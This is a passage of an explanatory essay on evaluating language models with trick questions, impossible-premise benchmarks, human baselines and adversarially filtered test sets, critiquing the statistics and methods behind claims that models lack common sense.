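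Davis (2022) suspected that GPT-3 was really separating ordinary questions from unusual ones. He tested whether the same prompt would make it reject clearly meaningful questions that people seldom ask, such as Levesque's question about the crocodile in the steeplechase. A model that rejected anything unfamiliar would do well on Hofstadter's questions and fail on Levesque's. The sensible rewrites in the earlier trials can't rule out this explanation, because they included questions as ordinary as how many eyes a chicken has.

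The "yo be real" prompts therefore showed that GPT-3 could treat nonsense differently from sense, contrary to the simplest reading of Lacker's test. They did not establish that it recognised nonsense as such. A commenter on rictic's post reported that the later models behind ChatGPT and Bing answered Hofstadter's examples correctly, but by then the examples were public, and the same models still made things up elsewhere.

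### Impossible requests

Models in 2026 still accept impossible premises when a request includes practical details. Wu and colleagues tested this with SaliTrap, a benchmark of 1,145 requests in Chinese. In one, a student's exam results came out the day before yesterday, and the student plans to start studying the day after tomorrow to raise them. The request also lists the cost of tutoring and of a retake. In another, a worker must carry 300 kilograms of sand by hand in an open funnel, up to 8 kilograms at a time, and the user asks how many trips to schedule. A correct response points out the impossibility and doesn't give a plan or figure that ignores it.

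Experts wrote the benchmark's first examples, and language models generated the rest. Other models checked that each request still contained its trap, couldn't be completed without dealing with it, and sounded natural. Then four strong models took turns answering. Wu and colleagues kept the requests that produced failures and had the others rewritten to hide the trap better. They repeated the test five times to exclude accidental failures. The benchmark therefore consists of requests that at least one strong model got wrong. Wu and colleagues say it does not estimate how often such failures occur in everyday use.

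Twelve models then answered every request. The table gives the results for six of them. Its last column, calculated from the other two, shows how often a model complied after noticing the trap early in its response.

| Model | Avoided the trap | Noticed it early but complied | Complied, as a share of early notices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 54.8% | 13.5% | 20% |
| GPT-5.5 | 45.5% | 21.7% | 32% |
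| GLM-5.1 | 27.1% | 44.0% | 62% |
| Kimi K2 | 23.9% | 42.4% | 64% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 23.8% | 16.1% | 40% |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 8.8% | 23.8% | 73% |

Claude Opus 4.7 had the best avoidance rate of the twelve, and eight models avoided fewer than 30% of the traps. (The comparison is not entirely clean, because Claude Opus 4.7 also rewrote and judged requests while the benchmark was being built.)

Wu and colleagues give much higher figures for compliance. They say that GLM-5.1 complies 86.2% of the time even after recognising the trap, and the corresponding figure for Claude Opus 4.7 is 53.1%. Their formula is

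index = complied after noticing early ÷ (complied after noticing early + noticed late)

The index leaves out every response in which the model noticed the trap and avoided it, so it can't be the chance that a model complies once it has noticed the trap.

Some replies graded as compliance may also have been useful. For example, a reply could warn that sand will run out of the funnel, suggest a bucket instead and work out that 300 kilograms takes 38 trips. That reply could count as a failure, because the grading instructions count a response as compliance if it spots the trap early and then goes on to lengthy planning or calculation for the user.

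### Asking again without the distraction

To find out whether the models lacked the relevant knowledge, Wu and colleagues retested four of them with three kinds of prompt. In one, they added a hint that the request might be impossible. In another, they told the model that the request contained an impossible premise. In the last, they left out the request and asked only about the premise, for example whether studying can change the result of a past exam.

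| Model | Hint | Told of the trap | Premise alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 89.6% | 90.4% | 91.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 60.1% | 95.5% | 94.1% |
| Kimi K2 | 92.9% | 92.8% | 90.1% |
| GLM-5.1 | 98.8% | 98.9% | 96.5% |

Wu and colleagues conclude from these success rates that the failures are ones of "elicitation, not competence". Elicitation means choosing the prompt, settings and tools to bring out what a model can do. In their view, the models had the common sense they needed, but the details of the request kept them from using it.

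The experiment supports a much narrower conclusion, because it retested the model only on requests where it had already noticed the trap early and then complied. We would expect the model to identify the same trap again. For DeepSeek-R1, these requests made up 16.1% of the benchmark. The experiment did not retest the roughly 60% of requests where the model had neither avoided the trap nor noticed it early, which is where missing knowledge is most likely to be found.

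To test the broader claim, researchers would need to ask about the premise of every failed request and mix in premises that are unusual but possible. Every premise here was impossible, so a model inclined to call things impossible could have done well without knowing much about funnels or exams.

As a remedy, Wu and colleagues propose starting each request with an instruction to check first whether the tools, materials and conditions meet the task's real-world requirements. This raised GLM-5.1's avoidance rate from 25.9% to 57.4% and DeepSeek V4 Pro's from 13.4% to 42.5%. Two other instructions helped somewhat less. But Wu and colleagues report results only for requests with a trap, and a model that declared every task impossible would score 100% on those. On CORE-100, an instruction to imagine that something important was unavailable made DeepSeek-R1 apply constraints that weren't there.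 The SaliTrap results can't rule out that their instructions do the same.

Even with the instruction, GLM-5.1 avoided the trap in little more than half of the requests, although it carried out only 0.4% of them without raising any objection. So in most of its failures, it seems to have mentioned the problem and produced the plan anyway. To fix that, the model would have to treat the problem as a reason to stop, and more knowledge about the physical world would not be enough.

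### Tests that nobody could pass

Sometimes a model fails a test that no solver could pass. *The Illusion of Thinking*, a 2025 study by researchers at Apple, tested reasoning models on puzzles of increasing size. Beyond a certain size, accuracy fell to zero, which the researchers took as a sign of a basic limit on the models' reasoning. One puzzle was the Tower of Hanoi, in which a solver moves a stack of disks between pegs, one disk at a time. Solving it with n disks takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves, or 1,023 for 10 disks and 32,767 for 15.

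Critics, including Alex Lawsen, objected that the models had to write out every move and could run out of room. Even without a length limit, a model that got each move right 99.9% of the time would complete 1,023 moves without a mistake only about 36% of the time (0.999¹⁰²³ ≈ 0.36). Asking for a short program that prints the moves would test whether the model knows the method. The critics also found that some of the river-crossing puzzles had no solution. Six pairs of people can't cross under the puzzle's rules in a boat that holds three, so failing to solve that puzzle isn't evidence that a model lacks the ability.

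The objection about unsolvable puzzles is decisive for those puzzles, but the objection about length only partly succeeds. Some failures began well before the models reached their output limits, and giving the models the method for the Tower of Hanoi barely helped. Whether this is a failure of reasoning depends on whether "reasoning" includes carrying out a long procedure without a mistake. People who know the method would also make mistakes in 1,023 moves if they had no disks to look at, but a computer program would not.

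### When "it could have done it" stops being a defence

A person who asks an assistant about the car wash will not think to add a formula from job interviews. If they suspected that the question needed special instructions, they would probably have noticed the problem themselves. An ability that appears only under the right prompt is therefore of no practical use to them.

Harding and Sharadin allow for this by distinguishing a model's general ability from its ability in a particular deployment, meaning the product and circumstances in which people use it. To assess the second, a tester keeps fixed whatever users can't change and tries only prompts they might realistically write. In Jo's second study, for example, Claude could answer the car wash question after a short prompt but usually got it wrong with InterviewMate's long instructions. A customer deciding whether to trust InterviewMate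 needs to know about those failures, while a developer deciding whether to rewrite the instructions or wait for a better model needs to know that Claude can succeed.

A more serious objection is that the defence can become impossible to refute. Harding and Sharadin's definition requires only that the model succeed under *some* conditions, and there is always another prompt to try. A defender could also dismiss every failure by claiming that it wasn't a real attempt. Harding and Sharadin therefore want testers to decide in advance what counts as a real attempt, and they trust a verdict less when it rests on a narrow range of attempts.

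A prompt will also get more right answers if it supplies the step that the question was meant to test, as in "The car has to be at the car wash, so should I walk or drive?" Wu and colleagues removed most of the difficulty in the same way when they told models outright that a request rested on an impossible premise. Success with a prompt is much better evidence of an ability if the prompt contains nothing about the particular answer and works on many questions, including ones where the opposite answer is right.

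A claim that a model lacks an ability also needs a standard of evidence, and part of that standard is statistical. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) separates tasks that a model has almost no chance of solving from those that it solves reliably, with an unstable region in between. A model that is right one time in ten is in the unstable region, so it is wrong to say that it can't do the task. It takes about 300 straight failures to bring the upper limit on a model's success rate down to 1%, by the same calculation applied earlier to Opper's test. Even then, the result covers only one question under one set of conditions.

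The other part is a serious search for conditions in which the model succeeds. A failed search is stronger evidence that the ability is missing when the search was likely to find it if it existed. Suppose there is initially a 50% chance that a model has some ability. If a search would find that ability nine times out of ten when the model has it, a failed search lowers the chance to about 9%. If the search would find it only three times out of ten, the chance is still about 41%. Testers can estimate how likely a search is to find an ability by using it to look for similar skills they already know the model has.

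A convincing search for the ability would include several differently worded prompts, worked examples, room for written reasoning and tools such as a calculator. It would also help to involve someone who wants the model to succeed. With open models, testers can check whether the model assigns any probability to the right answer, as Hu and Frank did. Control questions are just as important. Nezhurina and colleagues could rule out several explanations for the errors about Alice's brother because the same models could count the girls in her family. If a model passes the controls but fails every other test, the best explanation is that it lacks the ability.

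Most tests with trick questions use only one or two prompts. This is enough to show that a model is unreliable under those prompts, but not whether it could do better under others.

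## Would people pass the same tests?

If people would also get a trick question wrong, a model's failure on it doesn't point to something that people have and models lack. Test-writers often assume that people would get it right. Tang begins the BrainBench paper with a question about returning a rental car to an agency across the street, and claims that every human immediately recognises the need to drive. The next sentence cites Opper's car wash test, but Opper's report on that test includes a poll of 10,000 people in which more than a quarter chose to walk.

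A human baseline also helps estimate how often a system with the ability still answers wrongly, which the odds calculation requires. Nearly all adults know that a car has to be at the car wash to be washed. If 28.5% of them say "walk" anyway, and a system with only a shortcut fails 90% of the time, one failure raises the probability that a system has only the shortcut from 50% to about 76%. The estimate is rough because people may fail out of boredom and models may fail in ways that people don't.

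### What a fair comparison requires

In *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues at Google DeepMind propose comparing AI systems with people by giving both the same tasks, instructions, worked examples, answer format and tools. The human sample would be large and represent adults who have at least finished secondary school.

The comparison also depends on how much effort each side makes. A reasoning model may write several pages before it answers, while a person who earns a few cents per question has good reason to hurry. A hurried person's mistake is weak evidence about what that person could work out.

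Burnell and colleagues suggest also reporting the share of people a system outperforms, because very different sets of scores can have the same average. If people average 70% on a test, everyone may have scored about 70%, or seven in ten may have scored 100% and the rest zero. A model that scores 75% beats everyone in the first case but only three in ten people in the second.

People and models also need the same scoring rule. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 simple questions about texts and images. The questions come in families of four, and under the strictest rule a model must answer all four correctly in four attempts each. The five best models averaged 85.8% under this rule. *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions* (Faisal, 2026) reports that four human raters averaged 90.8%, so people seem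 to be ahead.

But the raters' figure is for single attempts, on which the same five models scored between 96% and 98%. A person with a 90.8% chance of answering each question correctly would get 16 in a row right only about 21% of the time if every answer were independent (0.908¹⁶ ≈ 0.21). Real people would probably do better, since someone who can count the mugs in a picture will usually count them correctly again, but finding out how much better would require asking people repeatedly.

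### Trick questions that fool people

Hu and Frank's question about the chair and the coat is a variation on a famous one from the Cognitive Reflection Test. Shane Frederick published this three-question test in *Cognitive Reflection and Decision Making* (2005) to measure how readily people check the first answer that occurs to them. In the original question, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 in total, the bat costs $1.00 more than the ball, and people have to work out how much the ball costs.

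Most people first think of 10 cents. But then the bat would cost $1.10 and the two together $1.20. If the ball costs b dollars, the bat costs b + 1.00, so:

b + (b + 1.00) = 1.10, so 2b = 0.10 and b = 0.05

The ball costs 5 cents.

In another question, five machines take five minutes to make five widgets, and the solver has to say how long 100 machines would take to make 100. The right answer is five minutes, because each machine makes one widget in that time, but the tempting answer is 100. In the last question, a patch of lily pads doubles in size every day and covers a lake in 48 days. It covers half the lake after 47 days, though many people say 24.

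Frederick gave the test to 3,428 people, most of them university students. Only 17% got all three questions right, and 33% got none right. Even at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, where students did best, fewer than half had a perfect score.

He also asked people how many others would solve the bat and ball problem. Those who had fallen for the trap and answered 10 cents guessed 92%, while those who had correctly answered 5 cents guessed 62%. A question-writer's impression that "anyone would get this" is therefore poor evidence of how people would answer.

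The arithmetic isn't what makes the problem hard. Frederick found that people did much better when a banana and a bagel cost 37 cents together and the banana cost 13 cents more. That calculation is harder, but no tempting answer comes to mind. (The bagel costs 12 cents.)

People also accept false premises. In *From Words to Meaning* (1981), Thomas Erickson and Mark Mattson asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark. Participants knew the Bible story, in which Noah built the ark, but 81% answered "two". Psychologists call this mistake the Moses illusion. It depends on the wrong name being plausible, and hardly anyone is fooled when the question names Richard Nixon instead of Moses.

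In the Moses illusion, people are asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark. Those who know it was Noah still answer "two" about 80% of the time, so a wrong answer is almost no evidence of ignorance. Someone who saw a model make this mistake could easily conclude that it didn't know who built the ark, but few would conclude that about a friend.

### What a good score predicts

Psychologists use the Cognitive Reflection Test because its three questions predict other behaviour. Frederick offered people a choice between $3,400 this month and $3,800 next month. Of those who got all three questions right, 60% chose to wait, compared with 35% of those who got none right. Later research found that the test also predicted how well people avoided other common reasoning errors, even after allowing for intelligence test scores.

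These findings about people presumably hold because the same habits and abilities affect many of a person's decisions. Someone who stops to check the price of the ball is likely to check other things too. A model may answer correctly for a different reason. The bat and ball problem appears with its solution in many books and web pages, so a model can learn to answer "5 cents" without learning to check anything else.

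A small change to the problem can distinguish between the two explanations. If the bat costs exactly $1.00 and the total is still $1.10, the ball does cost 10 cents, and a model that answers "5 cents" has probably repeated the famous solution. But even a model that gets both versions right has shown only that it can solve this problem. To use the test as psychologists do, researchers would have to give it to many models of similar age and size, then check whether the high scorers also did better on unrelated tasks.

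In 2023 Thilo Hagendorff, Sarah Fabi and Michal Kosinski published an early comparison in *Human-like intuitive behavior and reasoning biases emerged in large language models but disappeared in ChatGPT*. They wrote new questions in the style of the Cognitive Reflection Test and the Moses illusion and gave them to successive OpenAI models. The smallest models rarely gave the tempting wrong answer, because they hardly understood the questions. Larger, more fluent models gave it more often, but the models behind ChatGPT, including GPT-4, avoided most of the traps, even when the researchers stopped them from writing out intermediate steps.

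All those models are now several generations old, but the order in which these kinds of answers appeared still matters for interpreting a wrong answer. Hu and Frank's small models also gave strange answers where the larger ones gave the tempting one. A model has to understand a question fairly well before the question's cue can mislead it, so a new kind of mistake can be a sign of progress.

### The poll on the car wash question

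Wunderlich expected nearly everyone to say "drive" when Opper arranged its poll through Rapidata, a company that collects answers from large numbers of people online. In fact 71.5% did. With 10,000 answers, the margin of error from chance is less than one percentage point either way:

1.96 × √(0.715 × 0.285 / 10,000) ≈ 0.009

Wunderlich says people did better than 48 of the 53 models, but by his own figures they beat 46, since seven models were right at least eight times out of ten.

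A large sample does not make up for careless answers. Wunderlich describes the participants as having "two buttons and no time to think", and some of them may have tapped a button without reading the question. Suppose a share g of participants chose at random and a share c of the rest answered correctly. Then:

0.715 = (1 − g) × c + g × 0.5

If a fifth of them chose at random, about 77% of those who read the question got it right. If 57% chose at random, everyone who read it could have got it right. The poll result fits either possibility. (CORE-100's raters did much better on questions of this kind, but the researchers had selected the questions partly for the raters' agreement.)

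The conditions also differed, because each model had to give a reason for its choice while the participants only had to pick a word. Some participants might have noticed the car if they had been asked for a reason. The poll also had no paired question, such as one about buying a gift card at the car wash, so it can't separate people who thought about the car from people who would drive for any errand.

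Wunderlich compares the 71.5% with GPT-5's seven correct answers out of ten and concludes that the model was about as reliable as the average human. But the 71.5% doesn't measure how reliable individual people are, because each person answered only once. The poll could have included 7,150 people who would always say "drive" and 2,850 who would always say "walk". GPT-5's answers varied between attempts at the same question, so a user cannot tell which answer will come up, whereas a sensible friend might give the right one every time.

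The poll refutes the claim that any human would instantly answer correctly, at least when people answer quickly on a screen. It doesn't measure how many would get it wrong with a dirty car in front of them.

### SimpleBench and its nine participants

SimpleBench is one of the best-known attempts to measure a gap between people and models on questions of this kind. Its 213 multiple-choice questions cover space, time and social situations as well as plain trick questions. Each has six options, so random guessing would average 16.7%. Its creator, Philip of the YouTube channel AI Explained, originally claimed that English-speaking people could score 90% or more while leading models scored below 50%.

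The measured baseline was lower. SimpleBench's *Where Everyday Human Reasoning Still Surpasses Frontier Models* gives it as 83.7% from a "small sample" of nine people. Epoch AI notes that they answered only some of the questions. According to Tabbit, a browser company that summarised the benchmark's website in September 2026, each person answered 25 questions chosen at random. That would make 225 answers, or about one per question, so nobody could say which of the questions people find hard. (Nine people with exactly 25 questions each could average 83.6% or 84.0%, but not 83.7%, so at least one of these details must be slightly off.)

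The models did much worse than people at first. SimpleBench's late-2025 leaderboard lists GPT-4o at 17.8%, about what guessing would get, and the smaller GPT-4o mini at 10.7%. GPT-4o mini's score is so far below guessing that it suggests the model was systematically drawn to wrong options, as it would be if it was following the cues.

Scores then rose steadily. The last three model scores in this table come only from Tabbit's summary, which marks its figures as unverified.

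| Model | SimpleBench score |
|---|---|
| o1-preview | 41.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (June 2025 version) | 62.4% |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 76.4% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 81.9% |
| *Nine people* | *83.7%* |
| GPT-6 Astra | 83.6% |
| GPT-6 Astra Pro | 86.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 86.6% |

When Claude Fable 5 was the top model, SimpleBench still described people as outperforming every model it had tested. The difference was 1.8 percentage points, which is too small to support that claim. A different set of 213 questions of the same kind would have given a somewhat different score, and the usual 95% margin for a model near 82% is:

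1.96 × √(0.82 × 0.18 / 213) ≈ 0.052, or about 5 points either way

Each model answers every question five times, which averages out chance variation in its answers but adds no new questions. The human baseline also has a margin of about 5 points if its 225 answers are treated as independent, which makes the margin for the difference between the two scores about 7 points. The true margin is probably wider, because nine people can't represent everyone who finished secondary school.

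Claude Fable 5.1's lead of 2.9 points over the nine people is also too small to show a real difference. But o1-preview trailed them by 42 points, far more than chance could explain. SimpleBench is therefore good evidence that the models of 2024 did worse than people on its questions, but not that the best models of 2026 do better or worse.

The instructions may also have given the models an advantage. SimpleBench's standard prompt describes them as expert reasoners who "always pick the most realistic answer", which hints that an obvious calculation may be irrelevant. A fair baseline would give people the same hint. A prompt written specially for the benchmark improved scores only slightly, which SimpleBench took as a sign that "fundamental limitations remain". Later models scored about twice as high as o1-preview.

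Nobody seems to have checked the SimpleBench scores independently. In Signal to Noise's *Kimi K2 Thinking means business, as does LM Council*, Philip, the benchmark's creator, explains that Epoch AI or Scale AI had checked almost all the scores on his comparison page, but that the SimpleBench scores were his own. Epoch AI copies its SimpleBench figures from the benchmark's website, so its matching figures don't confirm his. Philip keeps the questions private so that models can't train on them, but this also makes it hard for others to test the baseline or look for mistakes in the answers.

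### A dispute over reading comprehension

In *Testing AI on language comprehension tasks reveals insensitivity to underlying meaning* (2024), Vittoria Dentella and colleagues compared seven language models with 400 people on questions about short statements that need no special knowledge. Both groups were told, for example, that John deceived Mary and Lucy was deceived by Mary, and were asked whether Mary had deceived Lucy. The models performed at about chance level overall, changed their answers often and did worse than the people. The researchers concluded that the models' errors were distinctly non-human.

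*A suite of LMs comprehend puzzle statements* (2026) re-examines this comparison and argues that it overestimated people and underestimated models. The original participants could reread the statement after seeing the question. In a preprint of the paper, *A suite of LMs comprehend puzzle statements as well as humans* (2025), new participants who could not reread it were significantly less accurate, and Falcon-180B-Chat, an open-weight model from 2023, outperformed them.

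Whether that experiment is fairer depends on what the test is for. People can't replay a conversation as they listen to it, so a test without rereading is closer to everyday comprehension. But a language model has the whole statement available while it answers, so taking the text away from people gives the model an advantage. If the conditions should be equal, the original test is fairer. The drop in people's scores does show that they had relied partly on careful rereading, which makes it harder to call the statements effortless for people.

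The other half of the argument is about how to measure the models. When the researchers scored Llama-2-70B on the probabilities it gave to the possible answers, instead of on the answers it wrote, its accuracy was close to perfect. Hu and Frank had found the same kind of improvement with less demanding tests. But people can't be scored this way, so the result is better evidence of what the model could do than of how it compares with people.

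People and the weaker models had trouble with the same questions. Both did especially badly on questions about actions that people often do to each other. If Anna kissed Ben, it doesn't strictly follow that Ben kissed Anna, but in ordinary conversation many people would assume that he did. This shared pattern of errors is hard to reconcile with the claim that the models' mistakes were distinctly non-human.

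The re-examination also covers separate judgements about whether sentences were grammatical. Other researchers had marked the models' judgements as wrong, but those judgements correlated with people's judgements of the same sentences. Some reasoning models came close to the marking standard when prompted to answer as an expert in grammatical theory. A model could therefore look wrong because it agreed with ordinary people rather than with linguists.

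The models in the original comparison are old, so neither side's figures describe current systems, but the dispute about method is still useful. A researcher can change the result by letting people reread, measuring a model's probabilities, or deciding whether a reasonable assumption about Ben counts as an error.

### When the answer key is wrong

Wrong answer keys make models and people look worse than they are. The official answer to Tang's question about the dead internet connection is to phone the provider. But many people would use their phone's mobile data to look for help. A model that suggests this has given good advice, but its answer is scored as a failure of common sense.

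*On Benchmarking Human-like Intelligence in Machines* (Ying, Collins and colleagues, 2025) reports how often people agree with benchmarks' official answers. The researchers took 30 questions from each of nine benchmarks and collected 2,685 responses from 117 people, about ten per question. On average, people agreed with the official answers 69.7% of the time. On a test of whether remarks are supportive, they agreed 45% of the time, less than the 50% expected from guessing.

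One remark in that test was "There's nothing wrong with the quotations or discussing her art." The official answer was "unsupportive", but participants rated the remark 69 out of 100 for supportiveness on average, so a model trained to agree with people would lose a point on it.

These figures don't mean that 30% of answers in benchmarks are wrong. Ying and colleagues chose the nine benchmarks partly because most of them deal with matters of judgement, such as morality, humour and social situations. Participants also moved sliders from 0 to 100 instead of picking an option, so the researchers had to convert their ratings into answers. Trick questions about counting or moving objects should have fewer disputed answers, but those that depend on what a speaker meant or what people normally do may have just as many.

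Even a few errors in a benchmark's answer key matter once models score highly. Suppose 3% of the official answers are wrong, about the rate OpenAI estimated for SimpleQA, and a model's mistakes are unrelated to those errors.

| Model's true accuracy | Score on the benchmark | Share of recorded errors that come from the key |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 48.5% | about 3% |
| 90% | 87.3% | about 21% |
| 97% | 94.1% | about 49% |

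The faulty answer key hardly matters for the weak model, but about half of the strongest model's apparent mistakes are right answers that the benchmark marks wrong. A collection of easy questions that a leading model fails is therefore likely to include many of the benchmark's own errors. The three brainteasers that every model missed in Tang's tests may be excellent trick questions, but their official answers are the first ones someone should check.

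Joshua Vendrow and colleagues checked questions in this way on a larger scale in *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* (2025). They revised questions from 15 popular benchmarks to remove wrong answers and ambiguous wording, then retested leading models. Many of the recorded failures had come from faulty questions, but the models still made real mistakes on the cleaned versions, including on primary-school maths word problems.

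## What happens when questions are chosen because models fail them

Faulty answer keys do the most damage when test makers keep questions because a model got them wrong. If errors in the key cause a fifth of a model's recorded mistakes, a test made up of those mistakes has wrong official answers for at least a fifth of its questions.

In adversarial selection, people write candidate questions, a model answers them, and the test-makers keep the ones it gets wrong. Careful test-makers then ask other people to check those questions.

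### Three tests and the models that filtered them

*Adversarial NLI* (Nie, Williams and colleagues, 2019) used the task that McCoy and his colleagues had studied, natural language inference (NLI), which means deciding whether one text guarantees the truth of another. Online workers received a passage and one of three labels: definitely correct, definitely incorrect, or neither. They had to write a statement that fit the label but that a model would label differently. In one passage, a goose runs onto a rugby field and the crowd chants its name. A worker wrote that the crowd believed they knew the goose's name. This follows from the passage, but the model labeled it "neither".

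The workers saw the model's probabilities after each attempt. They could try up to five times per passage in the first round and ten times in the later ones, and they earned a bonus for every model error that other people confirmed. The filter was Google's BERT in the first round and several versions of RoBERTa, a stronger model, in the second and third. The software picked one version at random for each attempt so that workers could not exploit the quirks of a single version.

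For *TruthfulQA*, Lin, Hilton and Evans (2021) wrote questions, such as whether coughing can stop a heart attack, that some people answer wrongly because of a popular misconception. They tried the questions on the largest version of GPT-3 and dropped those it consistently answered correctly, which left 437. They then used that experience to write 380 more, which they didn't test on the model. On the combined set, the best-performing model, GPT-3 with a prompt that encouraged truthfulness, answered 58% of the questions truthfully. A person who answered 250 of the questions was truthful on 94% of them.

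*Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) tests graduate-level knowledge rather than using trick questions, but its makers also chose questions because models failed them. Nearly 1,000 specialists contributed questions, with $500,000 in prizes for the best. GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1 tried every question, and o1-mini and o1-preview also tried those without images. A question with a short written answer passed only if all of these models got it wrong, while one model could get a multiple-choice question right. More than 70,000 attempts produced about 13,000 questions that passed, and human reviewers helped to reduce these to 2,500. Wu and colleagues likewise selected SaliTrap's impossible requests for the failures they produced.

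To interpret a score on such a test, we need to know which questions its makers discarded. In the first round of Adversarial NLI, BERT gave the intended label to about 70% of the statements that workers had written to fool it, and checkers confirmed an error on only 18%. BERT still scored 0% on the finished first-round test because the test contained only statements it had gotten wrong. Across all three rounds, checkers confirmed only about half of the models' apparent errors, so without this check the tests would have included many doubtful questions.

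### Example 1: two equally good models

Suppose two models each answer 900 of 1,000 questions correctly. Their errors are independent, meaning the second model is no more likely to fail a question because the first one did. The test-makers keep the 100 questions that the first model failed.

If the first model gives the same answers again, it scores 0%. The second model fails about a tenth of any group of questions chosen without regard to its answers, so it gets about 90 of the 100 right. Someone who saw only the finished test would conclude that one model has the ability and the other completely lacks it. If the test-makers had used the second model as the filter, the scores would have been reversed.

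Selection can exaggerate a gap between models and people in the same way. If people would get 95% of the original 1,000 questions right, and their errors are independent of the first model's, they will also get about 95% of the selected 100 right. Their lead over that model would then grow from 5 percentage points on the original questions to about 95 on the selected ones.

Different models' errors are rarely fully independent, because models learn from similar text and some questions are harder for all of them. When questions are chosen because one model failed them, a second model does worse on them the more errors the two share.

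| Errors that both models make | Second model's score on the 100 questions |
|---|---|
| 10 (independent errors) | 90% |
| 50 | 50% |
| 100 (identical errors) | 0% |

Adversarial NLI compared BERT with a RoBERTa model that had the same training for the task. On an ordinary test, they scored 91.3% and 92.6%. On questions that BERT had failed, RoBERTa scored 47.6%, while guessing would get about 33%. That was far better than BERT's 0%, but far below the 92.6% expected if the questions had been ordinary and the two models' errors independent. The models evidently shared many weaknesses, but the workers who wrote the questions had also tried to make them difficult. In the third round, where the questions were filtered using RoBERTa models, BERT did better, scoring 28.8% to RoBERTa's 22.1%.

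### Example 2: one model asked twice

Now suppose that the first model's errors are random, so it has a 90% chance of answering any of the 1,000 questions correctly each time it is asked. It fails about 100 of them, and the test-makers keep those. When they ask those questions again, the model scores about 90%. The model hasn't improved, since the selected questions were never harder for it than the rest.

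Retesting a changed model only on its past failures can mislead a developer. The score could rise from 0% to 90% even if the change did nothing, an effect statisticians call regression to the mean. To account for this, the developer can also retest the old version on the same questions and compare the two scores.

Most models fall somewhere between fixed and random errors. Let p be the chance that a model answers a particular question correctly. The question enters the test with probability 1 − p, so the model's expected score on the selected questions, when it tries them again, is

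expected score = Σ p(1 − p) / Σ (1 − p)

where both sums cover all the original questions. Each of the imaginary models in this table scores 90% on the original 1,000.

| How the model makes errors | Score on its failures when asked again |
|---|---|
| It always fails the same 100 questions | 0% |
| It always gets 800 right and has a 50% chance on each of the other 200 | 50% |
| It has a 90% chance on every question | 90% |

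BERT's errors were fixed, because it gives the same label whenever it sees the same text. The models used to filter Humanity's Last Exam can give different answers to the same question. On the finished exam, GPT-4o scored 2.7% and o1 scored 8.0%, although the filter had removed nearly all the questions they answered correctly the first time. Phan and colleagues attribute these scores to variation between runs, and warn that small changes in scores near zero are weak evidence of progress.

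The scores were still very low, so the errors must have been mostly stable. Models that were not used in the filtering also did badly. Grok 2 scored 3.0%, and on the questions without images DeepSeek-R1 scored 8.5% and o3-mini 13.4%. The exam was therefore hard for the models of early 2025 in general.

### Comparing models on a filtered test

Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, studied how much the choice of filtering model matters. They filtered four existing tests separately with each of 18 language models. For each model, they trained many simple classifiers on its internal representations of the questions, removed the questions that these classifiers usually got right, and repeated the process on the rest. They then evaluated all 18 models on every version of the tests.

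Filtering with a stronger model generally made the tests harder for all models. On one test with three possible answers per question, most models originally scored between 80% and 90%. After filtering with the strongest model, none scored above 45%.

The filtered tests ranked models much less reliably. Rankings changed with the choice of filter, partly because the scores were so close together that a few questions could change the order. On two tests of common sense, where scores stayed further above chance, stronger models still tended to rank higher. A model typically fell several places when it was used to filter the questions, and none ever rose.

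In two of the tests, five people had labelled each question, and stronger filters also left questions on which these people agreed less. Phang and colleagues could not tell whether such questions were difficult, ambiguous or mislabelled. A model's wrong answer is evidence of a limit only if the question is difficult, so models can look worse on a filtered test just because it contains more disputed questions.

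The models in this study are old and small (the largest has 1.5 billion parameters), so its figures do not apply to current systems. But the filter model is at a disadvantage whatever its age or size, because of how the questions are selected, as Example 1 shows. Phang and colleagues recommend testing a wide range of models and not using the filter model to judge how hard a test is.

### Why difficulty is not enough

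Test-makers have a good reason to want hard questions, because improvements are harder to detect when models already score high. Bowman and Dahl (2021), in *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?*, explain that a few thousand questions are enough to detect an improvement from 80% to 81%, which removes a twentieth of the errors. Removing the same share of errors from a model at 98% raises its score only to 98.1%, and detecting this takes about a hundred times as many questions.

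Even so, they argue that collecting questions that models fail is "neither necessary nor sufficient" for a useful benchmark. In their view, a good benchmark meets four conditions: a high score means that the model is good at the task, the official answers are reliable, the test has enough questions to detect differences that matter, and it does not reward models for harmful social biases. Adversarial selection guarantees none of these. It only ensures that the model used to select the questions, and perhaps others like it, will do badly for the time being.

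Selection can also make a test less complete. If the filter model handles negation perfectly, every question about negation is removed. A new model that ignores the word "not" would then lose no points for it. Bowman and Dahl add that a new model can top the rankings by making different errors from the filter model, even if it doesn't make fewer. This is how the second model in Example 1 gained its 90-point lead.

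They would prefer ordinary benchmarks, with occasional contests in which people try to fool several systems and the organisers compare how hard it is to find a valid failure in each. Adversarial NLI recorded a similar measure of difficulty. Workers made an average of 3.4 attempts per passage in the first round and 6.4 in the second, while the share of statements that produced a confirmed error fell from 18% to 8%. The limit on attempts rose from five to ten, which may explain part of the increase in attempts. These figures are more informative than BERT's 0% because they include the attempts that failed to fool the model.

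### How a selected failure becomes a general claim

In *The Dangers of Underclaiming*, Bowman uses "underclaiming" for statements that make the best systems sound less capable than they are. One source is the delay between a model's release and the study of its weaknesses. From a 2021 conference, he randomly sampled ten papers that analysed trained language models. None covered a model released after summer 2019, and five studied only BERT, which came out in 2018.

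People who read both these papers and announcements of new systems will compare the newest models' successes with much older models' failures, and the difference can be very large. BERT scored slightly below chance on one set of Winograd schemas, while DeBERTa, a newer model that researchers could have analysed with the same methods, scored 96%.

Any model that makes errors will score 0% on a test made up of those errors. A careful person could also score 0% on a test built this way from their own answers, because people can reasonably disagree with the majority's answer to some questions. Bowman calls absolute scores on such tests "meaningless as measures of model capabilities". He found papers that cited Adversarial NLI without mentioning that its questions were ones a model had failed. One of them used it to support a claim that language models ignore negation.

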